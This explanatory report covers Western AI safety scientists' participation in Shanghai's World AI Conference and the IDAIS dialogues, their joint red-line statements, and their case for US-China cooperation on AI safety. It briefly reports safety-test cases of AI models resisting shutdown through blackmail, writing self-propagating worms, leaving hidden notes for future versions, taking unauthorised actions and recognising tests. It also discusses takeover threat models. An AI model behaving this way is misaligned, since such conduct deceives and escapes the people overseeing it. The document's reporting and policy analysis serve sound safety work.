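# Western AI safety scientists at Shanghai's World AI Conference and their case for working with China

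## Who took part, and in what role

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a state-backed conference and trade fair held every year in Shanghai. Several of the Western researchers best known for warning that advanced AI could end in catastrophe have spoken there since 2024, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. All three have also signed joint statements with Chinese scientists at a separate series of meetings, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). They hold that China and the United States both stand to lose if AI escapes human control, and should work together to prevent that even while competing over nearly everything else. Critics question their reasoning and whether China is the right partner.

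WAIC and IDAIS are easy to confuse because in July 2025 they met in the same city, one day apart, with many of the same people, but they otherwise have little in common.

### A trade fair and a closed meeting

WAIC began in 2018. The *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (Information Office of Shanghai Municipality, 2025) lists the 2025 hosts as the foreign ministry, the state planning commission, the ministries of education, science and industry, the internet regulator, three other national bodies and the city itself. The event is mostly commercial. In 2025, more than 800 companies exhibited across more than 70,000 square metres. A year later, *智能伙伴 共创未来* (2026), in the Communist Party newspaper 人民日报, reported more than 400,000 visitors and 177 purchasing groups, with intended orders of about 20 billion yuan.

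It is also a political stage. Premier Li Qiang opened the conference in 2024 and 2025, and no official of his rank had attended before that, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* notes. President Xi Jinping headlined it in 2026. An attendee that year, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, described leaders speaking in a separate building, across the street from the crowds in the expo hall. Safety has a modest place in all this: Concordia AI counted 16 forums on AI safety and governance in 2025, out of more than a hundred, and 15 the year before. But 2025 was the first year in which one of the flagship sessions took safety as its subject. (Concordia AI, a Chinese organisation that works on AI safety, is the most detailed chronicler of these events and also a participant. It runs its own forum at WAIC, and its chief executive signed the IDAIS statement of 2025.)

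IDAIS meetings are small and closed, and each ends in a signed text. Four people convened the first: Bengio, Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, who is a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the internet company Baidu who now also works at Tsinghua. It took place on 18–20 October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford. Zhang's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院) reported that more than 20 scientists and governance experts from China, North America and Europe attended. Only some of them signed the resulting statement. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that began as a project of the research group FAR.AI, organises the series.

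Diplomats call this kind of meeting a track-two dialogue, meaning talks on a matter of state between people who do not represent their governments. The usual precedent is the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Gardels places IDAIS in that tradition in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. Some participants are closer to government than others, though. The Chinese signatories in 2025 included Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and two staff members of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry.

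The dialogue has had five rounds. The second met in Beijing on 10–11 March 2024, in partnership with the Beijing Academy of AI, and had no link to WAIC, which took place in Shanghai four months later. The third was in Venice that September. The fourth met in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025. People mistake it for part of WAIC because the conference opened the next day and the Shanghai AI Laboratory both co-hosted the dialogue and helped organise a WAIC plenary. The fifth took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, according to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

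### The three scientists

Hinton, Bengio and Russell all warn of loss of control, in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. They also want governments to agree on red lines, which are things an AI system must never do or be able to do, whoever builds it.

Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his pioneering work on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. He retired from Google in 2023 and told Zhao, in *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*, that he timed the announcement so that he could warn of superintelligent AI taking control. He now fears this may be only a few years off, according to a television interview translated in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026).

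Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and chairs the International AI Safety Report, a regular survey of the evidence on AI risk. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview about the latest edition, he said several dangers had been purely theoretical until the past year, when AI models began to show early signs of deception and awareness of their own situation.

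Russell is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, and president of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The path to safe, ethical AI* describes the association's Paris conference. Russell has long feared that a machine could pursue a badly specified goal so competently that nobody could stop it.

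### Who was in the room

The table separates signatures, video messages and in-person participation for the two IDAIS rounds held in China and the two most recent conferences. Newspaper accounts tend to treat all three as the same thing. A dash means no record of the person has been found.

| | IDAIS Beijing, March 2024 | IDAIS Shanghai, July 2025 | WAIC, July 2025 | WAIC, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
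| Geoffrey Hinton | Signed; presence doubtful | In person; signed | In person | — |
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed; listed as attending | Remotely; signed | Keynote; probably by video | By video |
| Stuart Russell | Signed | In person; signed | Panel, in person | — |
| Gillian Hadfield | Signed; listed as attending | In person; signed | Panel, in person | — |
| Robert Trager | Signed | In person; signed | — | — |
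| Max Tegmark, Sam Bowman, Dan Hendrycks | — | Signed; no record of attendance | — | — |
| Sören Mindermann | — | — | — | Panel, apparently in person |

Sources conflict on whether Hinton attended the March 2024 Beijing meeting in person. FAR.AI's press release, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists him among the "attendees". But 宋 and 陈 (2025), in *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态*, reported that his WAIC talk sixteen months later was his first speaking appearance in China, and Concordia AI described the trip as apparently his first visit to the country. The likeliest explanation is that he joined the Beijing meeting by video or only signed its statement. Reports on these meetings use "attending" loosely. For example, 古 (2025), in *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家:确保高级人工智能系统的对齐与人类控制,保障人类福祉*, lists Bengio among those who attended the Shanghai round but notes in brackets that he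 did so remotely.

Concordia AI credits Bengio with a keynote in the main forum of the 2025 WAIC and lists him among the participants in the safety plenary, and China Daily (2025) describes him as "engaging in intensive dialogues" there, but neither makes clear whether he attended in person. He more likely took part by video link, since he had joined IDAIS remotely the same week. He also spoke at the 2024 conference, at Concordia AI's forum on 5 July, where he presented the interim findings of his international report. Trager spoke at that forum too, as did Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Mark Nitzberg, who ran Russell's research centre.

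International Dialogues on AI Safety's *IDAIS-Shanghai* (2025) lists two of the remaining people as attendees: Hadfield, a professor of AI governance at Johns Hopkins University, and Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. It lists the other three only as signatories: Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute; Bowman, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic; and Hendrycks, who heads the Center for AI Safety and was then an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI. These three may have attended, but nothing public shows that they did. Their signatures commit them personally, not their employers.

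Two other Americans, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and former Microsoft chief research and strategy officer Craig Mundie, came to WAIC in 2025. Both have an interest in relations with China, but neither is a safety scientist and neither signed the IDAIS statement. Schmidt did propose red lines for AI in a public conversation with Harry Shum, another former Microsoft executive.

### Hinton's week in Shanghai

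Hinton came for a round of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and stayed for the conference. The dialogue produced the Shanghai Consensus, a statement on AI deception and human control. After the technical sessions, the scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, whom the organisers do not name, and to executives of Chinese technology companies.

On 24 July, while the dialogue was still under way, Hinton met Chen Jining, the Communist Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the 24-person Politburo, one of the Party's highest bodies. Yao, Schmidt and Mundie went with him. According to the city's brief English readout, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025), Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai and spoke of steering it in a "beneficial, safe, and equitable direction", while Hinton and the others praised the city's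 progress and hoped for stronger global cooperation. Concordia AI quotes a slightly franker version of the readout, in which the visitors say that AI's progress "must be balanced with safety".

Hinton gave the opening keynote of WAIC on 26 July, titled "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?". He warned that AI agents will want to survive in order to reach the goals that people give them, as Jin and Qian (2025) reported in *'AI Godfather' Geoffrey Hinton Warns About AI Takeover Risks at WAIC*. More than 1,200 guests from about 30 countries and regions were in the audience, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference* (2025).

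The same day, Hinton held a public conversation with Zhou Bowen, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, at the plenary on the frontiers of science. Zhou had also taken part in IDAIS that week. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Global experts explore AGI-science integration at 2025 WAIC* (2025) calls the exchange "thought-provoking" but does not report what either man said. It does list the seven areas in which Zhou's laboratory had results to announce. According to Concordia AI, Hinton was also at the safety plenary.

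Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and other ministry officials during the conference. Long said that China attaches great importance to both the development and the safety of AI. According to the ministry's account, as quoted by Concordia AI, Hinton said that AI "poses multiple safety risks and must remain under human control" and called it a promising area for cooperation.

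The readouts show that the meetings took place, who attended, and that everyone favoured safety and cooperation in general terms. They omit which risks the two sides discussed and record no commitments. Concordia AI thought Hinton had probably raised loss of control, because he had talked about little else in public.

Hinton later told the comedian Jon Stewart, in an interview transcribed by Singju Post, that in China he had talked to a member of the Politburo, an engineer who had done postdoctoral work at Imperial College London. Hinton did not name him, but Chen did research at Imperial in the 1990s and is the only Politburo member Hinton met, according to the published record. Hinton said the man "really understood" that AI will become more intelligent than people and that somebody has to work out what would stop it from taking over. The conversation left Hinton more optimistic that Chinese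 leaders understood the danger, and he thought American politicians did not.

This is one guest's impression of one conversation with a host who had good reason to be agreeable, and no one else who was present has given a public account of it. It is decent evidence that the subject came up at a high level, but weak evidence of what the Politburo thinks, let alone what it would do.

### The 2026 conference

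Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) shows all four founders of IDAIS, Russell, Yao, Bengio and Zhang, in the front row in London in April 2026. Russell and Bengio, the two Western founders, were much less visible in Shanghai in July. Bengio sent a video to the WAIC science forum on the 17th. Mindermann, a technical researcher on AI science and policy at Cambridge, and Jeff Wu, an independent researcher, joined the forum's discussion of how openly developers should release powerful models. *中外学者共议AI能力边界与安全底线* (龙 and 王, 2026) mentions a video link only for Bengio, which suggests that Mindermann and Wu attended in person.

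No known report mentions Hinton or Russell taking part in WAIC 2026 in any form. Either could have spoken at one of the conference's many side forums without journalists mentioning it, but Hinton's presence the year before made headlines, so a second visit would very likely have been reported. Yao did appear, and Xinhua's *세계인공지능대회 '사상가 포럼', 中 상하이서 열려* (2026) includes a photograph of him speaking on 19 July.

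Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, another Western Turing laureate, was on the main stage that year. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (the training of AI systems by trial and reward), told the opening forum that people who fear AI exaggerate how fast it is advancing. According to 凤凰网科技's *图灵奖得主重磅发言：AI还"比较弱小且不可靠"* (2026), he called present systems rather weak and unreliable, though very useful. The organisers of WAIC want eminent foreign scientists, and do not seem to mind much whether those scientists warn about AI or play down the fears.

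## What the joint statements ask for

The Western scientists and their Chinese colleagues set out what they agree on in the five IDAIS statements. Like speeches at WAIC, the statements bind no government, but they call for specific bans and duties, so readers can check how much progress anyone has made on them.

### The Beijing statement

The Beijing statement of March 2024 is the most specific of the five. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories drew five red lines:

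- Autonomous replication or improvement. They want no AI to "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Building a new AI system of similar or greater ability counts too.
- Power seeking. No AI should act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development. No AI should "substantially increase" anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or breach the treaties on biological and chemical weapons.
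- Cyberattacks. No AI should be capable of carrying out, on its own, attacks that cause "serious financial losses or equivalent harm".
- Deception. No AI should be capable of consistently misleading its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines.

The lines on self-improvement, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so a system that could do any of these things crosses a line even if it never does them. The line on power seeking forbids only actions, and the one on weapons depends on how much help a system gives. Bans on an ability are stricter but harder to enforce, because an inspector has to establish what a system could do in circumstances that have not arisen. The deception line also protects the inspections, because inspectors can learn little from testing for the other four if an AI can fool its makers about its abilities.

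Words like "unduly", "substantially" and "consistently" leave a great deal to the judgment of whoever applies them. The signatories knew this and asked for methods to turn the red lines into workable tests before there was a real risk of any system crossing one. They also called the list incomplete and promised to build on it at later meetings, but neither the Venice nor the London text adds any red lines.

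To enforce the red lines, each country would first register AI models and training runs above some threshold of computing power or capability, so that its government knew what developers there were building and could stop a dangerous model from spreading or operating. National regulators would also adopt matching rules against crossing the red lines. To give countries a reason to do so, the signatories wanted access to global markets to depend on an international audit. The auditors would examine a country's regulations rather than individual models, much as aviation authorities judge another country's oversight of its airlines instead of inspecting every aircraft. A country with lax rules would lose foreign markets even for its safe AI products. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most here, are also the best placed to ignore an auditor. The signatories did not say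 who would conduct the audits or close the markets.

The burden of proof would fall on developers, who would have to show convincingly that a model would not cross a red line, by rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proof. Regulators would not have to show that it was dangerous. This is a very high bar. Six months later, in Venice, many of the same people conceded that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding of a model" and cannot guarantee that an advanced one is safe.

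The signatories also called on AI developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

### The Shanghai Consensus

By July 2025 the scientists thought that part of the danger had arrived. The Safe AI Forum's account, in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, opens with the Shanghai Consensus's statement that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI pointed out that earlier IDAIS statements had placed such risks largely in the future.

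The organisers say the Consensus backs this claim with several examples and case studies, though their summary names none. By then, striking results had been public for two months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *artificial intelligence is facing a crisis of control* recounts a safety test that Anthropic reported in May 2025, in which a model learned that it was about to be shut down and tried to blackmail its creator over an extramarital affair. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found a model trying to write self-propagating worms and leaving hidden notes for future versions of itself.

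Such results are good evidence of capability but weaker evidence of propensity, because the testers staged the situation. They cannot establish how often a model would do anything similar in ordinary use.

Later tests have not removed the difficulty. Britain's AI Security Institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in August 2026 by AI agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models, according to *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (Dong, 2026). These happened in controlled cyber evaluations and caused no known harm. Models have also become better at recognising tests, which makes their good behaviour in tests less reassuring. *AI mishaps are warning signs we can’t ignore* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) quotes an outside evaluator of Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic that February, who doubted for this reason that tests could yield much evidence about the model's alignment. Bad behaviour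 may also mean less if the model thinks the whole scenario is fictional.

The signatories asked governments to require safety assurance from developers, in the form of rigorous evaluation, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), and monitoring before and after release. They asked the international community to agree on red lines that outsiders can verify, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. They also called for research on systems that are "safe by design", meaning that engineers build safety in from the start instead of adding it to a finished model.

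The red lines in this version, which Concordia AI calls "behavioral", concern actions that AI must never take. They are narrower than the red lines in the Beijing statement, three of which forbade an ability, and are probably easier to verify, since an action can leave a trace.

### Oxford, Venice and London

Most of these requests go back to the Oxford meeting of October 2023. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) already includes mandatory registration, independent audits and the minimum of one third for safety. It also includes red lines, with a harsher penalty than anything in the Beijing statement. Developers would have to immediately shut down any system that crossed one, along with every copy. The Beijing statement later specified the red lines, which the Oxford signatories had left undefined.

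The phrase "global public good", meaning something that benefits every country whoever pays for it, appears in the English text from the earlier Oxford meeting, though the idea of AI safety as such a good is usually associated with the Venice meeting of September 2024. The Chinese text from Oxford has the vaguer "common interest" (共同利益), while the Chinese text from Venice uses the economists' term (公共产品).

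FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) reports that the Venice meeting concentrated on enforcing the Beijing red lines. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below the threshold would need only limited testing, but the developer of a model above it would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis strong enough to convince the scientific community that the design is safe. States could forbid further training until independent experts had approved it. An international body would bring national safety authorities together to agree on registration, incident reporting and emergency plans. The signatories also wanted research into verification, so that one state could eventually check another's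 claims through audits, software records or mechanisms on the chips.

The London declaration of April 2026 puts people's misuse of AI ahead of AI escaping control. In the bilingual text published by Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, the signatories predict that non-state actors "with minimal capacity" will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, a forecast that can be checked in spring 2027. They think some damage is now likely because preparation has lagged. The declaration then turns to biological misuse, which they expect to develop more slowly. Loss of control, a central subject in Shanghai nine months earlier, appears near the end, among the broader risks that the signatories think the trouble in cybersecurity should warn us about.

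In the London text, the signatories ask for thresholds of cyber capability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They want these "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but don't say whether they mean national law or a treaty. The text does not use the term "red line", which means a ban. Its thresholds would hold a model back until testers have examined it and defenders have had time to repair their systems. The delay matters more for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because nobody can recall them after release.

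The two language versions of the declaration do not quite match. In English, the main recommendation is that states "commit to prevention efforts". In the official Chinese translation, they commit to making those efforts together. The English text does call for coordination elsewhere, and singles out the United States and China, so the difference is one of emphasis. (The stakes differ as well: trillions of dollars and millions of lives in English, hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in Chinese. That looks like a slip.)

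The table compares the main requests by year.

| Asked of | 2024 (Beijing and Venice) | 2025 (Shanghai) | 2026 (London) |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Register large models and training runs; tie market access to an audit of national rules; set up an international body and emergency plans | Require safety assurance; agree on verifiable red lines and a body to coordinate checks | Protect critical infrastructure; build the capacity to test frontier models; put release thresholds into a legal compact; make screening of synthetic DNA and RNA orders mandatory |
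| Developers | Prove that models will not cross red lines; submit safety cases; spend a third of research budgets on safety | Evaluate, red-team and monitor models before and after release | Give vetted defenders early access; verify users' identity for the most dangerous capabilities; delay release where tests warrant it |
| Scientists | Turn red lines into tests; develop ways to verify claims; exchange researchers | Develop systems that are safe by design | Improve the filtering of dangerous biology from training data; find safeguards for open-weight models |

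Developers could act on most of the London requests within months, whereas a mathematical proof of safety would take longer. The request for money has shrunk over the same period. Signatories asked for one third in Oxford and Beijing. In Venice they asked for a set of research funds that should grow to "a significant fraction" of global spending on AI research, and in London they gave no figure.

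### Anthropic and the line on self-improvement

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models. The Beijing line on self-improvement is meant to cover this kind of work, but whether Claude has crossed it depends on how one reads a few words in it.

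Under "improve itself", the Beijing signatories explicitly included the creation of new systems of similar or greater ability, so Claude's work on its own successor counts. Some research at an AI company goes into safety or into understanding how models work, rather than making the next model more capable, so an auditor would first have to separate the work on a successor from the rest of the 26%.

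The phrase "approval and assistance" can be read in two ways. Suppose Claude could carry out every step of building a better model, and a manager only had to sign off each stage. If the line means that people must supply both approval and assistance, Claude would cross it, because it would no longer need the assistance. If only a system that needs neither crosses the line, Claude would not, because it would still need the manager's approval. The first, stricter reading seems more natural, since "assistance" adds little if a signature is enough. On that reading, a company could cross the line even if a person approved every step.

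"Explicit" is also unclear, because supervising work is different from approving it. A researcher might set Claude a goal on Monday and read the results on Friday, and Claude may have made hundreds of changes in between. Whether a person explicitly approved those changes depends on whether Monday's instruction counts as approval for all of them.

The most important words are "be able to", because the red line concerns what Claude could do without people. Anthropic's figure measures what Claude did with people involved, so it can mislead in both directions. If people contribute one step that Claude cannot manage, such as judging which of a hundred promising results will still hold in a much larger model, then Claude would not have crossed the red line even if it led 90% of the work. But Claude had already crossed it at 26% if it could do the other 74% too and people do that work only out of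 habit or caution. The Shanghai wording would be simpler to apply because it concerns conduct, and nothing in Anthropic's estimate suggests that Claude improved itself without permission.

So an auditor would need measurements that Anthropic's estimate does not provide. The most direct way to get them would be to give Claude a small model and a fixed amount of computing power in a sealed environment, withdraw human help one step at a time, and see at what point it can no longer produce a better model. At full scale this experiment would risk breaching the red line, so the auditor would have to run small versions and extrapolate. The early-warning thresholds from Venice suit this purpose.

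The auditor would also need the company's records to see how many changes to training code, data and runs a named person approved in advance, how long that person took, and how often they refused. Someone who approves everything within a minute is hardly reviewing the changes. The auditor would need to know whether Claude can start a training run, or copy the files that make up the model, without a key that only a human holds. People would also have to rate a sample of the work afresh, because a regulator who relied on the present estimate would be relying on Anthropic's models to report how much they can do, which the deception line is meant to prevent.

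Judging by the published figure, Claude has probably not crossed the line, since it led only about a quarter of the work and people supervised that quarter. But the figure doesn't prove this, and in Beijing IDAIS put the burden of proof on developers. Under that rule, the doubt counts against Anthropic until it produces the missing measurements.

### What became of the red lines

Researchers have taken up the idea. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework with red lines and early-warning indicators for dangers including self-replication, strategic deception and uncontrolled autonomous AI research. According to Concordia AI, a companion report tested 18 leading models against them. Official documents also mention self-improvement. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* quotes a September 2026 warning about it from China's main AI standards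 body.

The lines themselves have held up less well. According to the London signatories, some frontier systems can now carry out offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks, and can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. If that is right, systems have very likely crossed the Beijing line on cyberattacks, unless "autonomously" is read so narrowly that it excludes attacks a person merely starts. Systems also appear to be nearing the weapons line. The London text refers to controlled studies in which AI gave people "substantial" help with virology laboratory protocols, though that is still some way from designing a weapon. Several of the London signatories had also signed in Beijing, but the declaration does not mention that systems may have crossed lines drawn there two years before.

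The most ambitious attempt to get governments to adopt red lines came from outside IDAIS. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025 before the UN General Assembly, asked governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026. Hinton and Bengio signed it. The organisers left governments to choose the lines, but wanted them to be "clear and verifiable", to build on existing frameworks and companies' voluntary commitments, and to hold every provider of advanced AI to the same thresholds.

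The Future Society, one of the organisations behind the call, has since worked on what the lines might be. Its *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) covers loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, as the Beijing statement did, but also AI control of critical infrastructure, lethal autonomous weapons and human rights. The longer list may attract more supporters, but it includes matters in which the great powers have military interests, which makes an agreement by December harder.

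No such agreement exists in early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline. In July, the UN Secretary-General came close to naming a red line when he said that humans must keep control over "every life-and-death decision" and urged governments to adopt common approaches to testing (UN News, 2026). Hopes for a global approach rest largely on the United States and China. According to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), each sees the other as the problem.

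The US and Chinese governments talked about AI in September, around Xi's three-day visit to the White House. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes these talks alongside that month's discussions at the UN. According to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), the two sides agreed to continue talks on AI safety and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. This resembles the incident reporting in the Venice statement. The system would not forbid either government, or any company, to build anything.

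## Why they say rivals should cooperate

Hinton asks rival states to share what they learn about keeping AI friendly, since each would suffer if the other's system escaped. He does not ask either government to stop building AI. Russell goes further and wants the race to slow down. Bengio wants rules that bind both sides, and he worries about both people who use AI to gain power and AI that nobody controls.

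### Hinton's keynote

Hinton's argument at WAIC in July 2025 starts with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Jin and Qian quote him as saying that agents will want to survive and to achieve the goals people assign them, and will seek more control to do both. Nobody has to program these aims into an agent, because it cannot finish a task after someone switches it off, and money, access and computing power help with almost any task. Hinton repeated the point in September 2026, saying that an AI could turn against people even if nobody meant any harm, because it "may derive subgoals" that lead it to do so, as Ma (2026) reports in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*.

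This reasoning shows that survival and control are useful for most goals. Whether a trained system will pursue them is an empirical question, and staged tests like Anthropic's blackmail case do not support Hinton's claim that such systems "will" do so.

Hinton then compared AI to a tiger cub, a cute pet whose owner must either train it never to attack or get rid of it before it grows up. He thinks we cannot get rid of AI. In an interview summarised in 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026), he said that it is too valuable in science, medicine and education, and that the economic interests behind it are too strong. He does not trust an off switch either, because an AI much cleverer than its operators would persuade them not to use it, as an adult can persuade a three-year-old.

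All this depends on AI becoming far more intelligent than people, and Hinton now expects that sooner than he once did. In the interview that 观察者网 translated, he said he used to think it was 10 or 20 years away, but worried insiders at the big technology companies changed his mind. Their worry is useful evidence because they see models that the public does not, but it isn't independent, because their companies profit from the belief that their products are about to change everything.

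Hinton does not expect states to cooperate on offensive uses of AI such as cyberattacks, lethal autonomous weapons and fake videos, where their interests conflict, according to *‘Godfather of AI’ warns governments to collaborate before it’s too late*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster RT. He may be slightly too pessimistic. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That is a military matter, though an easy one to agree on, because neither country gives up anything it wants.

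Takeover is different, in Hinton's view, because no country wants it. He told Jin and Qian that any country that found a good way to prevent it would be "very happy to share it" with the others. For that to be true, governments must believe in the danger, and they must expect to suffer from an escape wherever it happens. Hinton himself has doubts about one of them. Cooperation should be fairly easy for "rational" nations, he told reporters in Shanghai, but might be "difficult" for the United States under its current administration. (Whether Beijing shares the fear is a question for the next section.)

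He cited the Cold War as a precedent. RT describes the comparison as one with Soviet-American work on nuclear non-proliferation, which is an imperfect match because non-proliferation kept the bomb away from other countries and did little to make the superpowers' own weapons safer. Bucknall and colleagues offer a closer parallel. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of its permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries could see the benefit of avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The Cold War is therefore good evidence that rivals will share a safety device, but much weaker evidence that they will slow down, since the arms race continued and the Soviet stockpile grew for another two decades.

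Hinton concluded that countries should build a "network of institutions" to work on AI that does not want to get rid of people. Each country would do its own "sovereign" research and share the results without having to open its best models to a rival.

The network would have no finished method to share, because nobody has one. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that, a few weeks after the conference, Hinton suggested developers give AI something like "maternal instincts", so that it cares about people even when it is cleverer than they are. This describes the goal but not how to train a model to have such instincts. Hinton has since called for a stronger institution than the network. In October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). Containing AI would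 presumably require some power over what states and companies build, which a network for swapping research would not have.

### Russell on the arms race

In an interview with Jin (2025) at WAIC 2025, published as *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*, Russell said he hoped to reduce the "arms race mentality" in which everyone tries to be first to create superintelligent machines. He said that AI people can control and trust is "the only technology that has value". If he is right, a country gains nothing by being first to build a superintelligent system it cannot control.

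At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Russell argued that companies keep racing because none can disarm alone. He believes that the head of every major AI company wants to disarm, but that competitors would overtake any company that did so by itself and investors would throw out its chief. Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*, reports that analysts expected American spending on AI to pass $600 billion that year, which gives some idea of the pressure. Only governments can bind every company at once, and Russell called their failure to do so "a total dereliction of duty".

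But governments face the same problem. A government that restrains its own companies may fear that the other country's companies will carry on. Russell's solution is to persuade each government separately that the danger is real, which he said was why he had come to New Delhi. This would work if both governments came to believe that they had nothing to gain from winning the race.

But AI well short of superintelligence is still valuable. It can break codes, design weapons and do the work of millions of people, and its owners may be able to keep control of it. Nobody knows how advanced it can get before they lose that control. A government could accept everything Russell says about superintelligence and still race as far as it thinks is safe. If two governments do this, they may not discover the limit until they have passed it.

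### Bengio on misuse and power

According to 龙 and 王's report, Bengio said in a video he sent to WAIC in July 2026 that growing machine intelligence could do great good, but would be seriously dangerous if people made reckless decisions or used it only to benefit a few. He called on every country to recognise misuse of AI as a security challenge shared by all humanity. The report does not mention him raising loss of control, though he has signed all the main IDAIS warnings about it.

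In an interview with Transformer earlier that year, Bengio said an international agreement is in states' "rational interest": "You want the other guy to follow some rules, and vice versa". He thinks states managed nuclear risk this way, and he grows more hopeful that they will do it again as evidence of danger accumulates. He is describing a bargain in which each side accepts a limit only because the other does. Hinton's proposal is different, because a state that shares a safety method can gain even if it gets nothing back.

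Misuse also gives rivals a less reliable reason to cooperate than AI takeover does. A home-made pandemic would threaten both China and the United States, but a cyberattack on one can benefit the other. Bengio's example of misuse in that interview was the use of Anthropic's Claude Code in cyberattacks in late 2025, allegedly by a Chinese state-sponsored group. A government that runs such operations may not want to help its rival stop them.

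In London in April 2026, Bengio and Russell nevertheless called for joint action on AI-enabled cyberattacks, a subject on which Hinton had thought cooperation unlikely. Hinton was talking about attacks by states, whereas the London declaration is mainly about attackers outside government, so they do not flatly contradict him. Rivals do sometimes work together against non-state threats. Bucknall and colleagues, for example, cite agreements between China and the United States to fight money laundering through cryptocurrency. In practice the two kinds of attack are hard to separate, because better defences against criminals also hinder a state's own hackers.

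Bengio differs most from the other two on concentrated power. He told Transformer that politicians might use AI to entrench themselves against opponents, that companies might use it to build or keep monopolies, and that neither danger gets enough attention. Hinton's plan does little about this and could make it worse, because an AI that reliably obeys its owner, though safer in one sense, is also what an aspiring dictator would want.

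Bengio has also planned for what to do if treaties fail. In a 2023 *Journal of Democracy* essay, he proposed that secure laboratories under multilateral oversight develop defences against rogue AI, with safeguards to keep the work under democratic control. Such defences might need AI nearly as capable as the system they must stop. A democracy seems unlikely to give them to a rival, so his position allows states to keep some safety work to themselves while sharing the rest.

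### Sharing and slowing down: an invented example

A made-up example shows how much reason a shared fear can give two rival states to cooperate. Suppose an AI takeover would do 100 units of harm to each state, whoever built the system, and each state's AI has a 10% chance of escaping. Each state then faces an average of 10 units of harm (10% of 100) from its rival's system alone.

Now suppose one state has a safety method that would cut its rival's risk of an AI escape from 10% to 6%. If it shares the method, its expected loss from the rival's system falls from 10 to 6, a gain of 4. The method may also help the rival in other ways, for instance by making its AI more useful to its army or exporters. Sharing still benefits the first state if that help harms it by less than 4. The rival does not have to offer anything in return, which makes Hinton's proposal easier to carry out than a treaty.

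The incentives for slowing down are different. Suppose a state that slows down cuts its own chance of an escape by 6 percentage points. This is worth 6 to each state, since both would suffer from the takeover. But a state that slows down alone also loses a lead worth 10, which its rival gains. The table shows the result for one state, compared with a world in which both race.

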